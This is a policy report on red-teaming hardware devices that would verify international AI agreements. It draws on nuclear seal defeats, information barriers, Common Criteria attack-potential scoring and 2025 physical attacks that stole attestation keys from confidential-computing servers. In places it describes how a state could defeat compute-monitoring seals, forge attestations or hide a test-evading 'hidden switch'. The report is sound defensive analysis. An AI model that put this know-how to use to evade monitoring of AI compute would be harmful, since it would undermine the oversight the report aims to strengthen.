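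In *Tamper-Indicating Seals* (2006), Johnston reports that his team studied 244 seal designs in detail and defeated every one. The designs ranged from simple mechanical seals to electronic ones, and their prices differed by a factor of 10,000. A person working alone could defeat most of them in about two minutes each, and any of them within about 30 minutes.

| Measure | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|
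| Time to carry out an attack | 43 seconds | 1.4 minutes |
| Tools and supplies for the first attack on a design | $5 | $78 |
| Supplies for each later attack on that design | 5 cents | 62 cents |
| Time to devise an attack that worked | 12 minutes | 2.3 hours |

Johnston stresses that carrying out the attacks took only basic tools and skills that almost anyone could acquire, but the people who devised them, in a median of 12 minutes, were specialists who often needed much longer to become proficient. Los Alamos National Laboratory had earlier announced an average attack time of four minutes and a maximum of two hours. The later figures may be lower because the team had improved with practice. A state could assemble a similar team and give it years to practise.

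More expensive seals were barely harder to defeat, with each extra dollar adding an average of 0.3 seconds to the attack. Electronic seals had more parts to attack, and inspectors tended to believe the electronic reader even when the seal showed obvious damage. AI verification would rely heavily on electronic readings, so its inspectors could easily make the same mistake.

The studies also found a simple, inexpensive countermeasure for about 60 per cent of the attacks, a more complicated one for another 30 per cent, and none for the rest. Often the remedy was to change how people installed or checked the seal, for example by giving inspectors a genuine seal for comparison, which most did not have. A red team's contract should therefore ask it to propose countermeasures as well as report whether it defeated the device.

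Inspectors' abilities need testing too. At a conference on seals, Johnston's team asked 72 tamper-detection experts to pick out the food and drug packages that an undergraduate had tampered with. The experts did no better than chance. Consumer packaging is a much easier target than a nuclear seal, and Johnston gives no comparable figure for how often trained nuclear inspectors missed the team's attacks.

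It is unclear how representative the 244 seals were. Johnston estimates that more than 5,000 kinds exist, so the team studied under 5 per cent of them, and the article does not describe a random sample. But the team did not concentrate on weak products. Half of the designs had critical uses, including 46 used for nuclear safeguards somewhere in the world. If those 46 had been a random sample of nuclear seals, the team's success against all of them would imply, with 95 per cent confidence, that no more than about 6 per cent of nuclear seals could have resisted the team's attacks. However, some of the 46 may have come from national programmes rather than the IAEA, and the results are 20 years old.

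Johnston traces the weakness to the way seals store evidence. An ordinary seal has to preserve signs of tampering until an inspector arrives, which gives the intruder time to hide them. The Los Alamos team's alternative stores a secret when the inspector installs it and erases the secret as soon as it detects an intrusion. An intruder who builds a perfect copy still does not know what secret to put in it, and has a 1 in 65,536 chance of guessing a two-byte one. The parts for one prototype cost less than $8. The FlexHEG design, whose enclosure wipes its keys when someone breaks in, works similarly. However, the Los Alamos team invented these seals itself, and Johnston reports no attempt by outsiders to defeat them.

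### How the IAEA assesses its equipment

According to *Simultaneous Authentication and Certification of Arms-Control Measurement Systems* (MacArthur, Hauck and Thron, 2012), in most IAEA inspections the agency designs and builds the equipment and satisfies itself that it works. The inspected state can then check it. This order makes the verifier mainly responsible for finding weaknesses, and the verifier has the strongest reason to look for ways the state could cheat.

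Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL), a US government laboratory, had reviewed the agency's vulnerability assessments by 2001. *Authentication Assurance Level Application to the Inventory Sampling Measurement System* (DeVaney, Kouzes and colleagues, 2001) lists the review among its companion papers. A treaty body for AI would want to know how often the agency's seals and cameras failed, who attacked them and what happened next. The agency has reason to keep these details confidential, because a cheat could exploit a published weakness before inspectors replaced the equipment.

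Johnston and colleagues found that makers of nuclear monitoring equipment rarely included serious tamper detection, and they thought that many kinds of surveillance hardware were highly vulnerable to false inputs. This evidence is weaker than their work on seals because they inferred the vulnerability from the equipment's poor tamper detection. They also criticised the IAEA for doing little or no background checking on its inspectors and the staff who interpreted their data. A red-team trial that examined only the device would not detect a bribed inspector.

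The team shared its methods with a rival state's experts when Johnston gave a talk, *Vulnerability Assessments of Tamper-Indicating Seals* (2006), in Moscow to a joint US–Russian working group on tamper-indicating devices. Two governments can therefore discuss how to attack a seal without first agreeing to trust each other's assessment of it.

### Authentication and certification

To nuclear specialists, authentication is how the verifier gains confidence that the equipment reports truthfully. Certification is how the host, the state whose facility is under inspection, satisfies itself that the equipment is safe and will not reveal secrets. PNNL includes in certification everything the host must do before it allows the system to operate in its facility. Nuclear certification differs from commercial security certification, in which a laboratory assesses how well a product resists attack.

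The two processes are hard to reconcile because the inspectors cannot see all the data. A warhead's radiation can reveal its design, so the host will not share the full measurement. Engineers therefore put an information barrier between the detector and the inspector. It compares the measurement with a standard that both sides have agreed on and releases only the result. However, the barrier would also hide any tampering with the measurement.

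The parties' design requirements mostly overlap. Of the 14 design principles that MacArthur and colleagues list, ten help both parties, including simplicity and full documentation. Two of the others matter only for certification and two only for authentication.

The harder disagreement is over who examines the finished device last, because the host could use that inspection to swap in a part that produces a false result, and the verifier could use it to add a hidden transmitter. MacArthur and colleagues expect each side to insist on the last private inspection. Once the device has measured a real warhead, the host is unlikely to let the verifier open it, because it might still contain secrets.

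A demonstration in front of both parties would not be enough to show that the equipment can be trusted. In *Authentication and Certification Approaches for Information Barriers*, Tolk (2007), from Sandia National Laboratories, warns that performance testing cannot detect a "hidden switch", a feature that makes equipment behave correctly during tests and falsify its results in use. Tolk recommends buying parts anonymously so that an adversary does not know which ones to alter. Specialists can then compare the device with a trusted copy using X-rays and microscopes. Tolk also wants every party to the agreement to carry out its own vulnerability assessment.

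### Choosing from identical copies

Random selection can avoid the dispute over the last inspection. The host first certifies several identical copies of the device. The verifier then picks one at random to use in the inspection and another to take home, where it can spend months taking it apart. The host still has the last private look at the copy in use, but it examines the copies before it knows which one the verifier will choose.

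The protection is easy to calculate. Suppose the host supplies *n* copies and has secretly altered *m* of them. Cheating succeeds if the copy in use is altered and the copy in the verifier's laboratory is not, which has a probability of

(*m* ÷ *n*) × (*n* − *m*) ÷ (*n* − 1)

With ten copies, the host does best by altering five, which succeeds 28 per cent of the time. If the verifier takes three copies home, the host does best by altering two. It then succeeds 13 per cent of the time, and the verifier catches it 53 per cent of the time. Those odds should deter a covert adversary if the penalty is severe.

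This calculation assumes that the laboratory always recognises an altered copy. If the hidden switch is too subtle to find, the host can put it in all ten copies and succeed every time. A mistake in the original design would also be in every copy. Random selection gives the verifier's experts time and privacy to look for such flaws, but it doesn't guarantee that they will find them.

Both copies must also remain unchanged after the verifier chooses between them. In *Random Selection as a Confidence Building Tool*, MacArthur, Hauck and colleagues say that random selection is not a "panacea", and that keeping the copies unchanged is difficult when a large instrument is in the host's facility, far from the border. The usual protection is a seal, but seals have the problem that Johnston's team found. MacArthur and colleagues suggest building instruments from small modules, which are cheaper to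 duplicate and easier to carry home, though modules that are too small are easy to lose track of.

The 2012 paper also excludes the case in which one party is not committed to the agreement. That is a reasonable starting point for engineers who have to design an instrument together, but a red-team trial has to assume that one party is not committed.

### The UK–Norway information barrier

Britain and Norway began building an information barrier together in 2007. Britain has nuclear weapons and Norway does not, so Britain could not let Norwegian inspectors see a warhead's design without breaching the Non-Proliferation Treaty. *The United Kingdom-Norway initiative* (Norway and the United Kingdom, 2010) describes how the device works. A detector records the energies of the gamma rays coming from a sealed container, and an electronic unit checks whether they match the declared material. The unit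 shows a green light if they match and a red one if they do not, then deletes the measurement.

Each country built a prototype from the same design, using ordinary commercial components that inspectors could check fairly easily. Before a measurement, the inspectors could ask the host to replace any module and could then examine the one it removed. Afterwards they might also examine every module except the one that processed the data. That module has to be excluded because it may contain secrets, even though it determines which light comes on.

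In June 2009 Britain and Norway tried both prototypes in a mock inspection in Norway. They swapped roles, so Norway played a nuclear power dismantling one of its ten remaining bombs and Britain sent the inspectors. The dummy bomb contained radioactive cobalt instead of plutonium. VERTIC, a non-governmental organisation specialising in verification, observed the planning and the exercise. Both prototypes worked, but the host supplied the inspection equipment and nobody authenticated it during the exercise. The trial therefore tested the procedure and the detector's performance, but a dishonest host could have gone unnoticed.

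A second exercise, in Britain in 2010, showed how secrecy can obstruct a vulnerability assessment. Norway and the United Kingdom's *The United Kingdom-Norway Initiative* (2015) reports that the hosts would not explain how they had built the container, so the Norwegian inspectors could not judge whether the seals or the radiation detector would be vulnerable when used on it. The inspectors also wondered whether the hosts could deceive the detector, and they left without a suitable inspection strategy. Inspectors may have to accept such restrictions under a treaty, so a red team should examine the equipment beforehand, at a site with full access.

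The engineers later adapted the device to plutonium. The new version checked whether the ratio of plutonium-239 to plutonium-240 exceeded an agreed threshold, which indicates weapons-grade material, without revealing the exact ratio. In autumn 2012 they measured samples of several hundred grams at the Dounreay nuclear site in Scotland, in the presence of inspectors from Euratom, the European nuclear safeguards authority. They then made the calculation more accurate and in 2014 tested it on internationally recognised plutonium standards.

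These measurements helped them estimate how often the device would give a wrong answer in a laboratory, but it remained unclear how to interpret a green light when the container's contents were unknown. The engineers had also written two versions of the software, one in a high-level programming language and the other in instructions close to the processor's own, to see which was easier to authenticate. The 2015 paper does not say which was. It describes the device as a research tool and says that several factors would make operational use challenging.

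Neither government paper reports an attack by an outside red team. Britain's Ministry of Defence asked outsiders to review its wider research on dismantling warheads and gave them access to classified information. But the review excluded the joint work with Norway, according to Anderson, Beach and colleagues (2012) in *Verification of Nuclear Weapon Dismantlement*. After eight years, experts from the two governments had built and measured the device, but neither government had reported how well it resisted someone trying to produce a false green light.

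No treaty depended on the results. In *The Disarmament Laboratory*, Plant (2019) notes that Britain belonged to no nuclear arms control agreement except the test ban treaty, and that nobody had verified Britain's own reductions. In the presentation *Disarmament Verification*, the Norwegian researcher Reistad (2016) described the field as still "scientifically unexplored", with few laboratories and test facilities. AI verification could stall in the same way if funders pay for prototypes but never for red-team attacks on them.

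Later designs try to make authentication easier. *Disarmament Hacking 2.0* (2021) describes a prototype built around a widely available single-board computer, which reduces the number of components that inspectors have to understand. *Improving Trust in Information Barriers through Separate Provisioning of Hardware and Firmware* describes a design in which the host supplies the hardware that handles its secrets. If someone else supplies the firmware, neither supplier fully controls that part of the device. Rival states could similarly supply different parts of an AI verification device, although a red team would still have to attack the assembled product.

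### Staged cheating and joint experiments

Anderson and colleagues describe Field Test 34, a 1967 American trial that tested inspectors against deliberate cheating. The trial presented inspection teams with 72 supposed nuclear weapons for dismantling at US plants, of which 40 were real and 32 were fake. The teams with the least access judged fewer than half of them correctly, which was worse than the 56 per cent they would have scored by calling every weapon real. The teams with the most access were right about 80 per cent of the time.

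The inspectors did much worse when checking the nuclear material removed from the weapons. The organisers staged 48 evasions during plutonium measurements, and the inspectors caught at most three. They caught none of the 32 staged during uranium measurements. The overall detection rate was about 4 per cent. The final report nevertheless called this "a substantial risk for the evader".

That judgement is defensible if a state has to cheat repeatedly. With an independent 4 per cent chance of detection each time, the state would be more likely than not to have been caught by the time of its seventeenth evasion. But the uranium results suggest that the chances depended on the method, and a state that discovered this could keep using the method that went undetected. A red-team trial should therefore report the detection rate for each kind of attack separately.

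Amodo suggests the 1988 Joint Verification Experiment as an inspiration for cooperation between rivals on AI verification. The United States and the Soviet Union had signed a treaty in 1974 that limited underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons, but they still disagreed about how to measure an explosion. The Americans favoured burying a cable near the bomb and measuring how fast the shock wave crushed it, which indicated the size of the explosion. Soviet officials had preferred seismic measurements. In August 1988 Soviet scientists took instruments to an American test in Nevada, and in September American scientists did the same at the Soviet test site near Semipalatinsk.

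The experiment tested whether each country could operate instruments at one of its rival's most sensitive sites and let both compare different measurements of the same explosion. The treaty came into force in 1990 with detailed rules for on-site measurement.

It was not a red-team trial, because both hosts announced the explosions in advance and helped the visitors install their equipment. Neither tried to disguise the size of its explosion, falsify the readings or conceal another test elsewhere. One explosion in each country was also too few to show how often the methods would fail. In an AI version, each state might run an agreed training job while the other measured it. That could reveal practical problems and build working relationships before anyone, including a rival state's own red team, began to attack the devices.

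Anderson and colleagues describe a smaller experiment in 1989, in which American scientists took their own detector aboard the *Slava*, a Soviet cruiser in the Black Sea, and placed it about 70 centimetres from the centre of a nuclear warhead for around 20 minutes. The Soviet side let them record the complete gamma measurement, which showed uranium and plutonium, apparently without revealing sensitive design details. Some people later suggested that the object was not a warhead, and an accurate measurement could not settle that doubt. Similarly, an accurate power probe could not rule out training on undeclared chips.

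### Where AI devices differ

An AI device may have to do far more than an information barrier, whose designers try to limit it to one job. Petrie and Aarne set 25 design goals for FlexHEG, including the ability to run general-purpose programs, control how the chip is used and accept new rules after installation. The plutonium test could use the same program for decades, but both sides would have to authenticate and certify every update to an AI device, because a new rule could introduce a hidden switch or a leak.

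The seal studies give reason to test Petrie and Aarne's assumption that nobody could open large numbers of tamper-evident enclosures unnoticed. At the average speed and cost Johnston found, one person could defeat ordinary seals on the 12,500 servers of a 100,000-chip cluster in about 290 hours, using less than $8,000 in supplies after the first attack. A purpose-built enclosure should be much harder to defeat, but finding out how much harder requires attacking one.

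Large numbers also give the verifier more chances to find tampering. If inspectors notice it on only 4 per cent of the altered servers they examine, they have a 98 per cent chance of noticing it on at least one of 100 altered servers, provided that the chances are independent. The state would therefore need an attack that almost never leaves a visible sign. Random selection would also be affordable on this scale. A sample of 300 chips would very probably include an altered one if one chip in a hundred were altered, and would cost $9 million at $30,000 a chip. Recognising the alteration inside a modern processor would be much harder.

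Attacks on AI verification devices are also likely to change faster than attacks on nuclear equipment. Plutonium will always emit gamma rays at the same energies, so a detector that recognises them now will still recognise them in 20 years. Training methods, number formats and chips change often, and each change gives the prover new ways to disguise its work. A treaty body should therefore repeat its attacks on an AI workload detector whenever the chips or software change substantially, whereas nuclear inspectors can still learn from a 2006 attack on a wire seal.

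## Security certification: scoring how hard an attack is

Makers of bank cards, passports and payment terminals hire commercial laboratories to open and attack their sealed products before sale, and the laboratories score how hard each successful attack was. The score, called the attack potential, combines the time, skill, knowledge, access and equipment that an attack needs. DARPA and ARIA published no pass mark for their trials, so a treaty body looking for one could start with these scores.

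### How a product earns a certificate

The Common Criteria is the main international standard for certifying product security. A maker first writes a security target, a document that describes the product, the threats it should resist and the protections it relies on. A laboratory then studies the design and attacks the product. A separate certification body reviews the laboratory's findings and decides whether to issue a certificate. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/482* (2024) created the EU's Common Criteria scheme, which has applied since February 2025 and does not let makers assess their own products.

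The laboratory works at one of five levels of vulnerability analysis, AVA_VAN.1 to AVA_VAN.5, and the higher levels assume more capable attackers. A draft European standard, CENELEC's *Cybersecurity requirements for platforms of smartcards and similar devices including secure elements* (2026), pairs AVA_VAN.4 with moderate attack potential and AVA_VAN.5 with high attack potential, the top of the scale.

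A product can pass at AVA_VAN.5 even if the laboratory knows how to break it. It fails only if some attack scores below the threshold for that level. A harder attack exposes a "residual vulnerability", which the maker has to monitor but need not repair. A readiness gate would need a similar rule, because experts may eventually find a way to break any device.

The maker has to supply design evidence, including source code where necessary, so the laboratory starts with more knowledge than most criminals would. But it has much less time than a state. *Application of attack potential to smartcards and similar devices* (2025), from the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, suggests about three person-months of testing for a new chip. At 180 working hours a month, that is 540 hours, compared with 13,000 in DARPA's FETT contest. Evaluators therefore don't always finish an attack, and may instead show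 that it would work and estimate how long the rest would take.

### The official point tables

Each attack earns points twice. The identification points cover the work of devising the attack and showing that it succeeds. The exploitation points cover the work of repeating it on another copy of the product, on the assumption that a different attacker does this with written instructions. The score is

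*S* = *I* + *E*

where *I* is the identification total and *E* is the exploitation total. Since an adversary can choose the easiest method, the product's rating depends on the attack with the lowest *S*.

ENISA publishes one table for smart cards and similar devices, where the protection is mostly in the chip, and another for "hardware devices with security boxes", where an enclosure provides much of the protection. According to the European Commission, the second group includes payment terminals, hardware security modules and the tachograph units that record lorry drivers' hours. The tachograph is probably the closest commercial parallel to a treaty device, because its owner may want to falsify the record.

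ENISA's *EUCC Certification Scheme* lists version 2 of both tables as final since December 2025. The points below come from the smart card document and ENISA's *Application of Attack Potential to Hardware Devices with Security Boxes* (2025). Each pair lists the identification points first.

| Factor | Level | Smart cards | Sealed devices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | Under an hour | 0 + 0 | 0 + 0 |
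| | Up to a day | 1 + 3 | 1 + 2 |
| | Up to a week | 2 + 4 | 2 + 3 |
| | Up to a month | 3 + 6 | 3 + 4 |
| | Over a month | 5 + 8 | 5 + 7 |
| | Over four months | 6 + 10 | – |
| Expertise | Layman | 0 + 0 | 0 + 0 |
| | Proficient | 2 + 2 | 1 + 1 |
| | Expert | 5 + 4 | 2 + 3 |
| | Experts in several fields | 7 + 6 | 5 + 6 |
| Knowledge of the product | Public | 0 + 0 | 0 + 0 |
| | Restricted | 2 + 2 | 2 + 2 |
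| | Sensitive | 4 + 3 | 3 + 4 |
| | Critical | 6 + 5 | – |
| | Critical+ (known to a few individuals) | 9 + * | – |
| Number of copies | Under 10 | 0 + 0 | – |
| | Under 30 | 1 + 2 | – |
| | Under 100 | 2 + 4 | – |
| | Over 100 | 3 + 6 | – |
| Type of copy | Without final firmware | – | 1 + 1 |
| | Working, but without real keys | – | 2 + 2 |
| | Fully operational | – | 4 + 4 |
| Equipment | None | 0 + 0 | 0 + 0 |
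| | Standard | 1 + 2 | 1 + 2 |
| | Specialised | 3 + 4 | 3 + 4 |
| | Bespoke | 5 + 6 | 5 + 6 |
| | Several bespoke types | 7 + 8 | 7 + 8 |
| Special test copies | Public or not needed | 0 | – |
| | Restricted | 2 | – |
| | Sensitive | 5 | – |
| | Critical | 9 | – |
| Window of opportunity | Unlimited | – | 0 + 0 |
| | Access for under an hour | – | 1 + 1 |
| | Access for under a day | – | 2 + 3 |
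| | Access for a week or more | – | 4 + 5 |

An asterisk means the attack is impractical, which gives the product a High rating against it. For sealed devices, the points for copies are multiplied by 1.5 if the attacker needs two, by 2 for three or four, by 4 for five to ten and by 5 for more than ten. The smart card document also classes equipment as standard if it costs up to €10,000, specialised if it costs up to €200,000 and bespoke if it costs more.

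The lowest score then determines the rating:

| Product resists attackers with | Smart cards | Sealed devices |
|---|---|---|
| No rating | 0–15 | 0–13.5 |
| Basic attack potential | 16–20 | 14–15.5 |
| Enhanced-basic | 21–24 | 16–24.5 |
| Moderate | 25–30 | 25–34.5 |
| High | 31 or more | 35 or more |

GlobalPlatform (2026), an industry association, repeated the smart card thresholds in slides from May. It also noted that the general Common Criteria method does not separate identification from exploitation. Separating them would be valuable in a treaty because a state could spend years devising an attack and then repeat it on thousands of devices with little effort.

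The "special test copies" in the table let laboratories save time without distorting the result. A maker may lend the laboratory a chip with some protections switched off, or one whose secret key the evaluators already know. The evaluators then calculate one score for what they estimate the attack would take without the special copy, and another for the work they actually did plus points for obtaining such a copy. They normally use the lower score. A red team with only a few months could use the same approach to investigate attacks that would otherwise take too long.

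### Scoring an attack on a sealed AI server

Suppose a state wants to open a sealed AI server, extract the key that signs its reports and close the enclosure without leaving a trace. The details below are invented, and the points come from the table for sealed devices.

| Factor | Devising the attack | Points | Repeating it | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time | Over a month | 5 | Up to a day | 2 |
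| Expertise | Experts in several fields | 5 | Expert | 3 |
| Knowledge | Sensitive design documents | 3 | Nothing further | 0 |
| Copies | Three working servers without real keys (2 × 2) | 4 | One operational server | 4 |
| Equipment | Specialised | 3 | Specialised | 4 |
| Window | Unlimited, in the state's own laboratory | 0 | Under a day | 3 |
| Total | | 20 | | 16 |

The score is 20 + 16 = 36, just above the threshold of 35. If this were the easiest attack, the server would earn the highest rating.

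A government could easily afford it. At the RAND paper's price of $30,000 a chip, the chips in three eight-chip servers would cost $720,000. Specialised equipment might add $200,000, and employing a dozen specialists for a year at $300,000 each would bring the total to about $4.5 million. That is a tiny part of the billions a state might spend on evasion.

The points also assume an outsider who has to obtain servers and avoid detection while using them. A prover already owns the servers and may be able to pass off the attack as a day of maintenance. Without the eight points for copies and the three for the window, the score falls to 25, which is only Moderate. If the manufacturer works for the same government and supplies the design documents, the score falls another three points to 22, which is Enhanced-basic. The enclosure is the same in all three cases, so a treaty body that used the official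 table unchanged would overestimate how well the enclosure resists its owner.

Cameras or surprise inspections could restore the three points for the window. Giving every device its own key would also help. Under the smart card rules, an attack gets no exploitation points if devising it reveals a master key that all the copies share, so a shared key would leave the server with only the 20 identification points.

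The score can also underestimate how hard it is to cheat, because it counts the effort of repeating the attack only once. If each server took an expert one day, defeating all 12,500 servers in a 100,000-chip cluster would take about 50 person-years. A treaty body would therefore want a separate figure for the effort each further attack takes.

The scale has little room at the top for an attacker with a state's resources. In the table for sealed devices, "over a month" begins after 180 hours of work, so 200 hours and 200,000 hours earn the same points. The smart card table adds a step at four months but treats an attack as impractical if it uses too many copies. The limit for devising one is the lower of 2,000 copies and

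*n* ÷ (1 + (log *n*)²)

where *n* is the number the maker expects to produce. For a production run of 100,000, the limit is 2,000. If each copy were a $30,000 AI chip, 2,000 of them would cost $60 million, a sum that would rule out most criminals but not a government running a secret AI programme. A treaty body would have to add bands above High, measured in money and person-years, to distinguish a device that resists a criminal gang from one that resists a state.

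### Physical security in FIPS 140-3

The US standard FIPS 140-3 takes a different approach. It applies to cryptographic modules, which may be chips, circuit boards or whole sealed appliances, and it sets four levels of physical security:

- Level 1 requires ordinary production-grade components and no special physical protection.
- Level 2 requires signs of tampering, which a coating or a seal can provide.
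- Level 3 requires a stronger enclosure and a circuit that erases unprotected secrets if someone opens a cover or door.
- Level 4 requires the module to detect penetration from any direction and to protect itself against abnormal voltages and temperatures.

Accredited laboratories check whether a module has the required features and passes the prescribed tests. They try to defeat some of the protections, but they do not estimate how much effort the easiest attack would take. Two modules can therefore both meet level 3 even if a specialist could break one in a day but would need a year to break the other. A seal can satisfy level 2, even though the Los Alamos team defeated every seal design it studied.

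A checklist costs less than a long trial, and two laboratories are more likely to agree on whether a tamper circuit exists than on how many months an attack would take. A treaty body could use one as an initial screen. FlexHEG's key-wiping enclosure would need something close to level 4. If a prototype could not detect someone drilling through its base, the designers could fix this before paying a red team.

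Neither standard can establish that a verification device measures the right thing, for example that a power probe's clamp is still in place.

### Cheap attacks on confidential computing

Confidential computing has to work in ordinary servers, which usually have no tamper-detecting enclosure. In autumn 2025, academic researchers published three physical attacks on the server processors that provide confidential computing: *Battering RAM* (De Meulemeester, Oswald and colleagues), *WireTap* (Seto, Duran and colleagues) and *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues).

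| Attack | Equipment cost | Access needed | Guarantees that failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Battering RAM* | About $50 | Brief physical access to the server | Secrecy of protected data on Intel processors; attestation on AMD processors |
| *WireTap* | Under $1,000 | Physical access and control of the system software | Secrecy of an Intel server's attestation key |
| *TEE.fail* | Under $1,000 | Physical access and control of the system software | Secrecy of attestation keys on newer Intel servers and of other keys on AMD servers; trust in Nvidia's confidential computing |

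A cloud customer might reasonably expect a guarded data centre to keep such attackers out, but a prover has both kinds of access from the first day. The equipment costs less than one-thirtieth as much as an H100.

A prover with a stolen attestation key could sign false reports. *TEE.fail* used keys from the main processor to undermine Nvidia's protection as well, without extracting a key from the AI chip, so a customer could believe an AI job was running securely when it was not. Lucid's testbed relies on attestations from both kinds of processor to support its claim about which model is loaded, so its red team should try attacks that start with the main processor.

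These attacks would probably score low on ENISA's scale. Under the smart card table, an attack would score 18, which is Basic, if experts needed more than a month to devise it using public information, fewer than ten machines and standard equipment (11 points), and a proficient person could repeat it within a day (7 points). The score depends on those assumptions, but it would have to rise by 13 points to reach High.

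Intel and AMD replied that physical attacks of this kind were outside their threat models, and AMD said it did not plan to issue fixes. Nvidia had not claimed to protect against such attacks either. A treaty body therefore cannot expect chipmakers to treat a successful attack of this kind as a fault and fix it.

Baker and colleagues had already warned that security features on the chip face severe challenges, including untrusted suppliers. They point out that some network taps and sensors could be added to insecure chips, which would remove the need to trust the chips' own attestations. But those devices also need protection, and Baker and colleagues list designing a tamper-proof server enclosure among the unsolved problems.

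### The limits of a certificate

In each of these cases, "secure" applied only to a particular threat model. A Common Criteria certificate likewise covers only a named version of a product, the threats in its security target, and attackers up to a stated level.

EU rules require every unit sold under a certificate to be strictly identical to the one the laboratory examined. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/2462* (2025) requires a new evaluation for major changes, which may weaken the assurance, but only maintenance procedures for minor ones. It lists repairing an exploitable vulnerability as an example of a major change. A gate should also require a new evaluation after such a repair, since the repair can introduce another flaw. The designers of an updatable device such as FlexHEG could reduce the work of re-evaluation by keeping the part that changes small.

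The evaluation may also cover only part of the product. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act regulates the full product throughout its life, and CEN-CENELEC (2025) warned manufacturers that a certificate might cover only a subset of that. An AI chip's certificate might likewise cover the circuit that stores its keys but not the counters that record its work. Ansari considers those counters the weakest basis for metering against an adversary, because they are accessible through firmware and were intended for debugging.

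A maker who writes the security target can leave out the threats that the product handles worst. The Common Criteria partly address this with protection profiles, which set common requirements for a whole category of product. In the EU, only a public body or a specifically approved certification body may certify a profile. States could negotiate a profile for each type of verification device and require makers to use it. The profile would name the owner as an attacker, include physical access and supply-chain collusion among the threats, and require protection for both the prover's data and the accuracy of the report. The parties would then have to agree on the threats before they knew whose device had failed.

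Even with a better profile, certification would cover attackers only up to a set level. EU laboratories working at the highest levels must be able to judge a product's resistance to skilled attackers with moderate or high attack potential, as the official tables define those terms. A device that deserves its High rating may still be defeated by a method that costs $5 million. A treaty body should treat the rating as a minimum requirement for admission to a state-level red-team trial.

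### Laboratories paid by the maker

The maker usually chooses the laboratory and pays for the evaluation, so a laboratory known for failing products may lose business to a more lenient one. The computer scientist Ross Anderson argued in *Security Engineering* that makers would look for the most lenient laboratory.

In *Thinking Inside the Box*, Drimer, Murdoch and Anderson (2008) attacked two certified and widely used models of payment terminal. They found that a person with basic skills and inexpensive equipment could obtain customers' card details and PINs. The individual protections mostly worked as intended, but the designers had combined them badly. Drimer and colleagues blamed the certification process as well as the manufacturers, and discussed how incentives in that process could produce such failures.

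Laboratories can also miss flaws at the highest Common Criteria level. In *EUCLEAK*, Roche (2024) reported a weakness in Infineon security chips that had gone unnoticed for 14 years and through about 80 evaluations at that level. An attacker needed physical access and about €11,000 of equipment to extract a secret key. An independent team can overlook the same flaw, so the case does not show that payment influenced the laboratories. If the laboratories all looked in the same places, changing who paid them might not have helped, and a treaty body would do better to hire people with different methods.

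Developers can also affect the score directly, because ENISA's rules let them challenge the laboratory's calculation before certification. The developer, the laboratory and the certification body settle the final score through discussion, and the certification body decides if they disagree. Challenges can correct mistakes, because a developer may know that an attack needs more time than the evaluators thought. But a few points can determine whether a product passes, and nobody in the discussion represents the people who will rely on the product. In a treaty version, the verifier should have the same right to argue that the score is too high.

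The schemes have safeguards meant to keep the maker's payment from influencing the verdict. In the EU, a laboratory needs accreditation for its technical competence. To work at the "high" assurance level, which covers AVA_VAN.3 to AVA_VAN.5, it also needs authorisation from a national authority, which interviews its staff and reviews at least one pilot evaluation. The certification body that checks the laboratory's findings is independent of it and undergoes peer assessment at least every five years. The Product Compliance Institute's *EU* (2024) reported on a draft amendment to update the accreditation rules for laboratories and add a document on accrediting certification bodies. The Commission adopted both changes in December 2024.

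National authorities must also check at least 4 per cent of certificates each year. If they chose at random, a certificate would have about an 18 per cent chance of being checked during a five-year life. They choose according to risk, so a doubtful certificate should have a better chance, but many will expire unchecked.

The certification body must withdraw a certificate if someone finds an exploitable vulnerability that the maker cannot fix. It can also reassess an unchanged product when the threats around it change, and a December 2025 amendment clarified the possible outcomes. Reassessment deals with attacks that become cheaper, as the attacks on confidential computing did, but it happens only if someone requests it or the certification body sees a reason for it.

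These safeguards make it harder for a laboratory to pass a bad product knowingly, but they depend on a government that wants honest results. In a treaty, the authority supervising the laboratory might belong to the state that intends to cheat. The EU's conditions for recognising foreign certificates suggest what a rival would demand. For certificates at the "high" level, the other country must have an independent public certification authority and agree to a joint system equivalent to peer assessment. Peer assessment within the EU can include visiting a laboratory and interviewing its evaluators about particular attack methods. Under similar conditions, the United States and China would each have to let the other's specialists question the people who know how to break its devices.

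## Who should attack, with what budget and access

The trials and proposals described so far differ widely in who attacks and what the attackers have to work with.

| Trial or proposal | Attackers | Budget | Access | Duration | Publication | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAND's order of work | Intelligence agencies or contest entrants | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Not begun |
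| Prize contest on mock agreements | Rival contest teams | Development budget of unstated size | Full control of their own clusters | Not stated | No rule for flaws | Not begun |
| Verifiable data centre | US intelligence agencies and others | Not stated | Complete installation | Not stated | Not stated | Not begun |
| Lucid's testbed | Outside team under the host institute | Not stated | 16 working H100s, including physical tampering | Within 18 months | All results, good or bad | None published yet |
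| FETT | More than 580 outside researchers | Cash for each valid flaw | Remote only | Three months, 13,000 hours | Totals | Ten flaws, four repaired during the contest |
| HACMS | Professional penetration testers | Not stated | Source code and documents, later administrator rights | Six weeks a round | Account by the organisers | Broke every original vehicle, but not the rebuilt ones |
| ARIA's Safeguarded AI | One independent team | £2 million to £3 million | Builders' work in progress, no physical attacks | One week in every eight | Every attempt reported to ARIA | None published yet |
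| Los Alamos seal studies | National laboratory team | Median of $5 in tools for the first attack | Seals in hand | Median of 12 minutes to devise an attack | Statistics | Defeated all 244 designs |
| EU smart card certification | Licensed laboratory | Paid by the maker | Design evidence and samples | About three person-months | Certificate, but not attack details | Missed one flaw about 80 times |
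| 2025 attacks on confidential computing | Academic researchers | $50 to $1,000 in equipment | Physical access | Not stated | Full papers | All three succeeded |

ARIA is the only sponsor to have published a budget for a professional attack team. No completed trial has given attackers all three advantages that a state owning the hardware could have: a device to keep, a helper inside the building, and influence over the factory.

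### What each group can find, and what it may hide

Academic laboratories are probably the best source of new physical attacks. Researchers build their careers on publishing, so they have little reason to hide a success, though they may hold it back for some months while the maker prepares a fix. Few journals want failed attacks, so a treaty body that relied on published research would seldom hear about devices that withstood a serious attempt. Academics also have little reason to spend a year on an attack that would work but contains no new idea.

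A security firm can be hired under a contract that lists every part of the device, requires an attempt on each, and asks for a record of failed attempts. But like a certification laboratory, the firm may play down a flaw if the builder is its client, or exaggerate one if the verifier is. Having both sides share the bill would help with this. The firm may also overstate how hard it tried, which detailed time records would help prevent.

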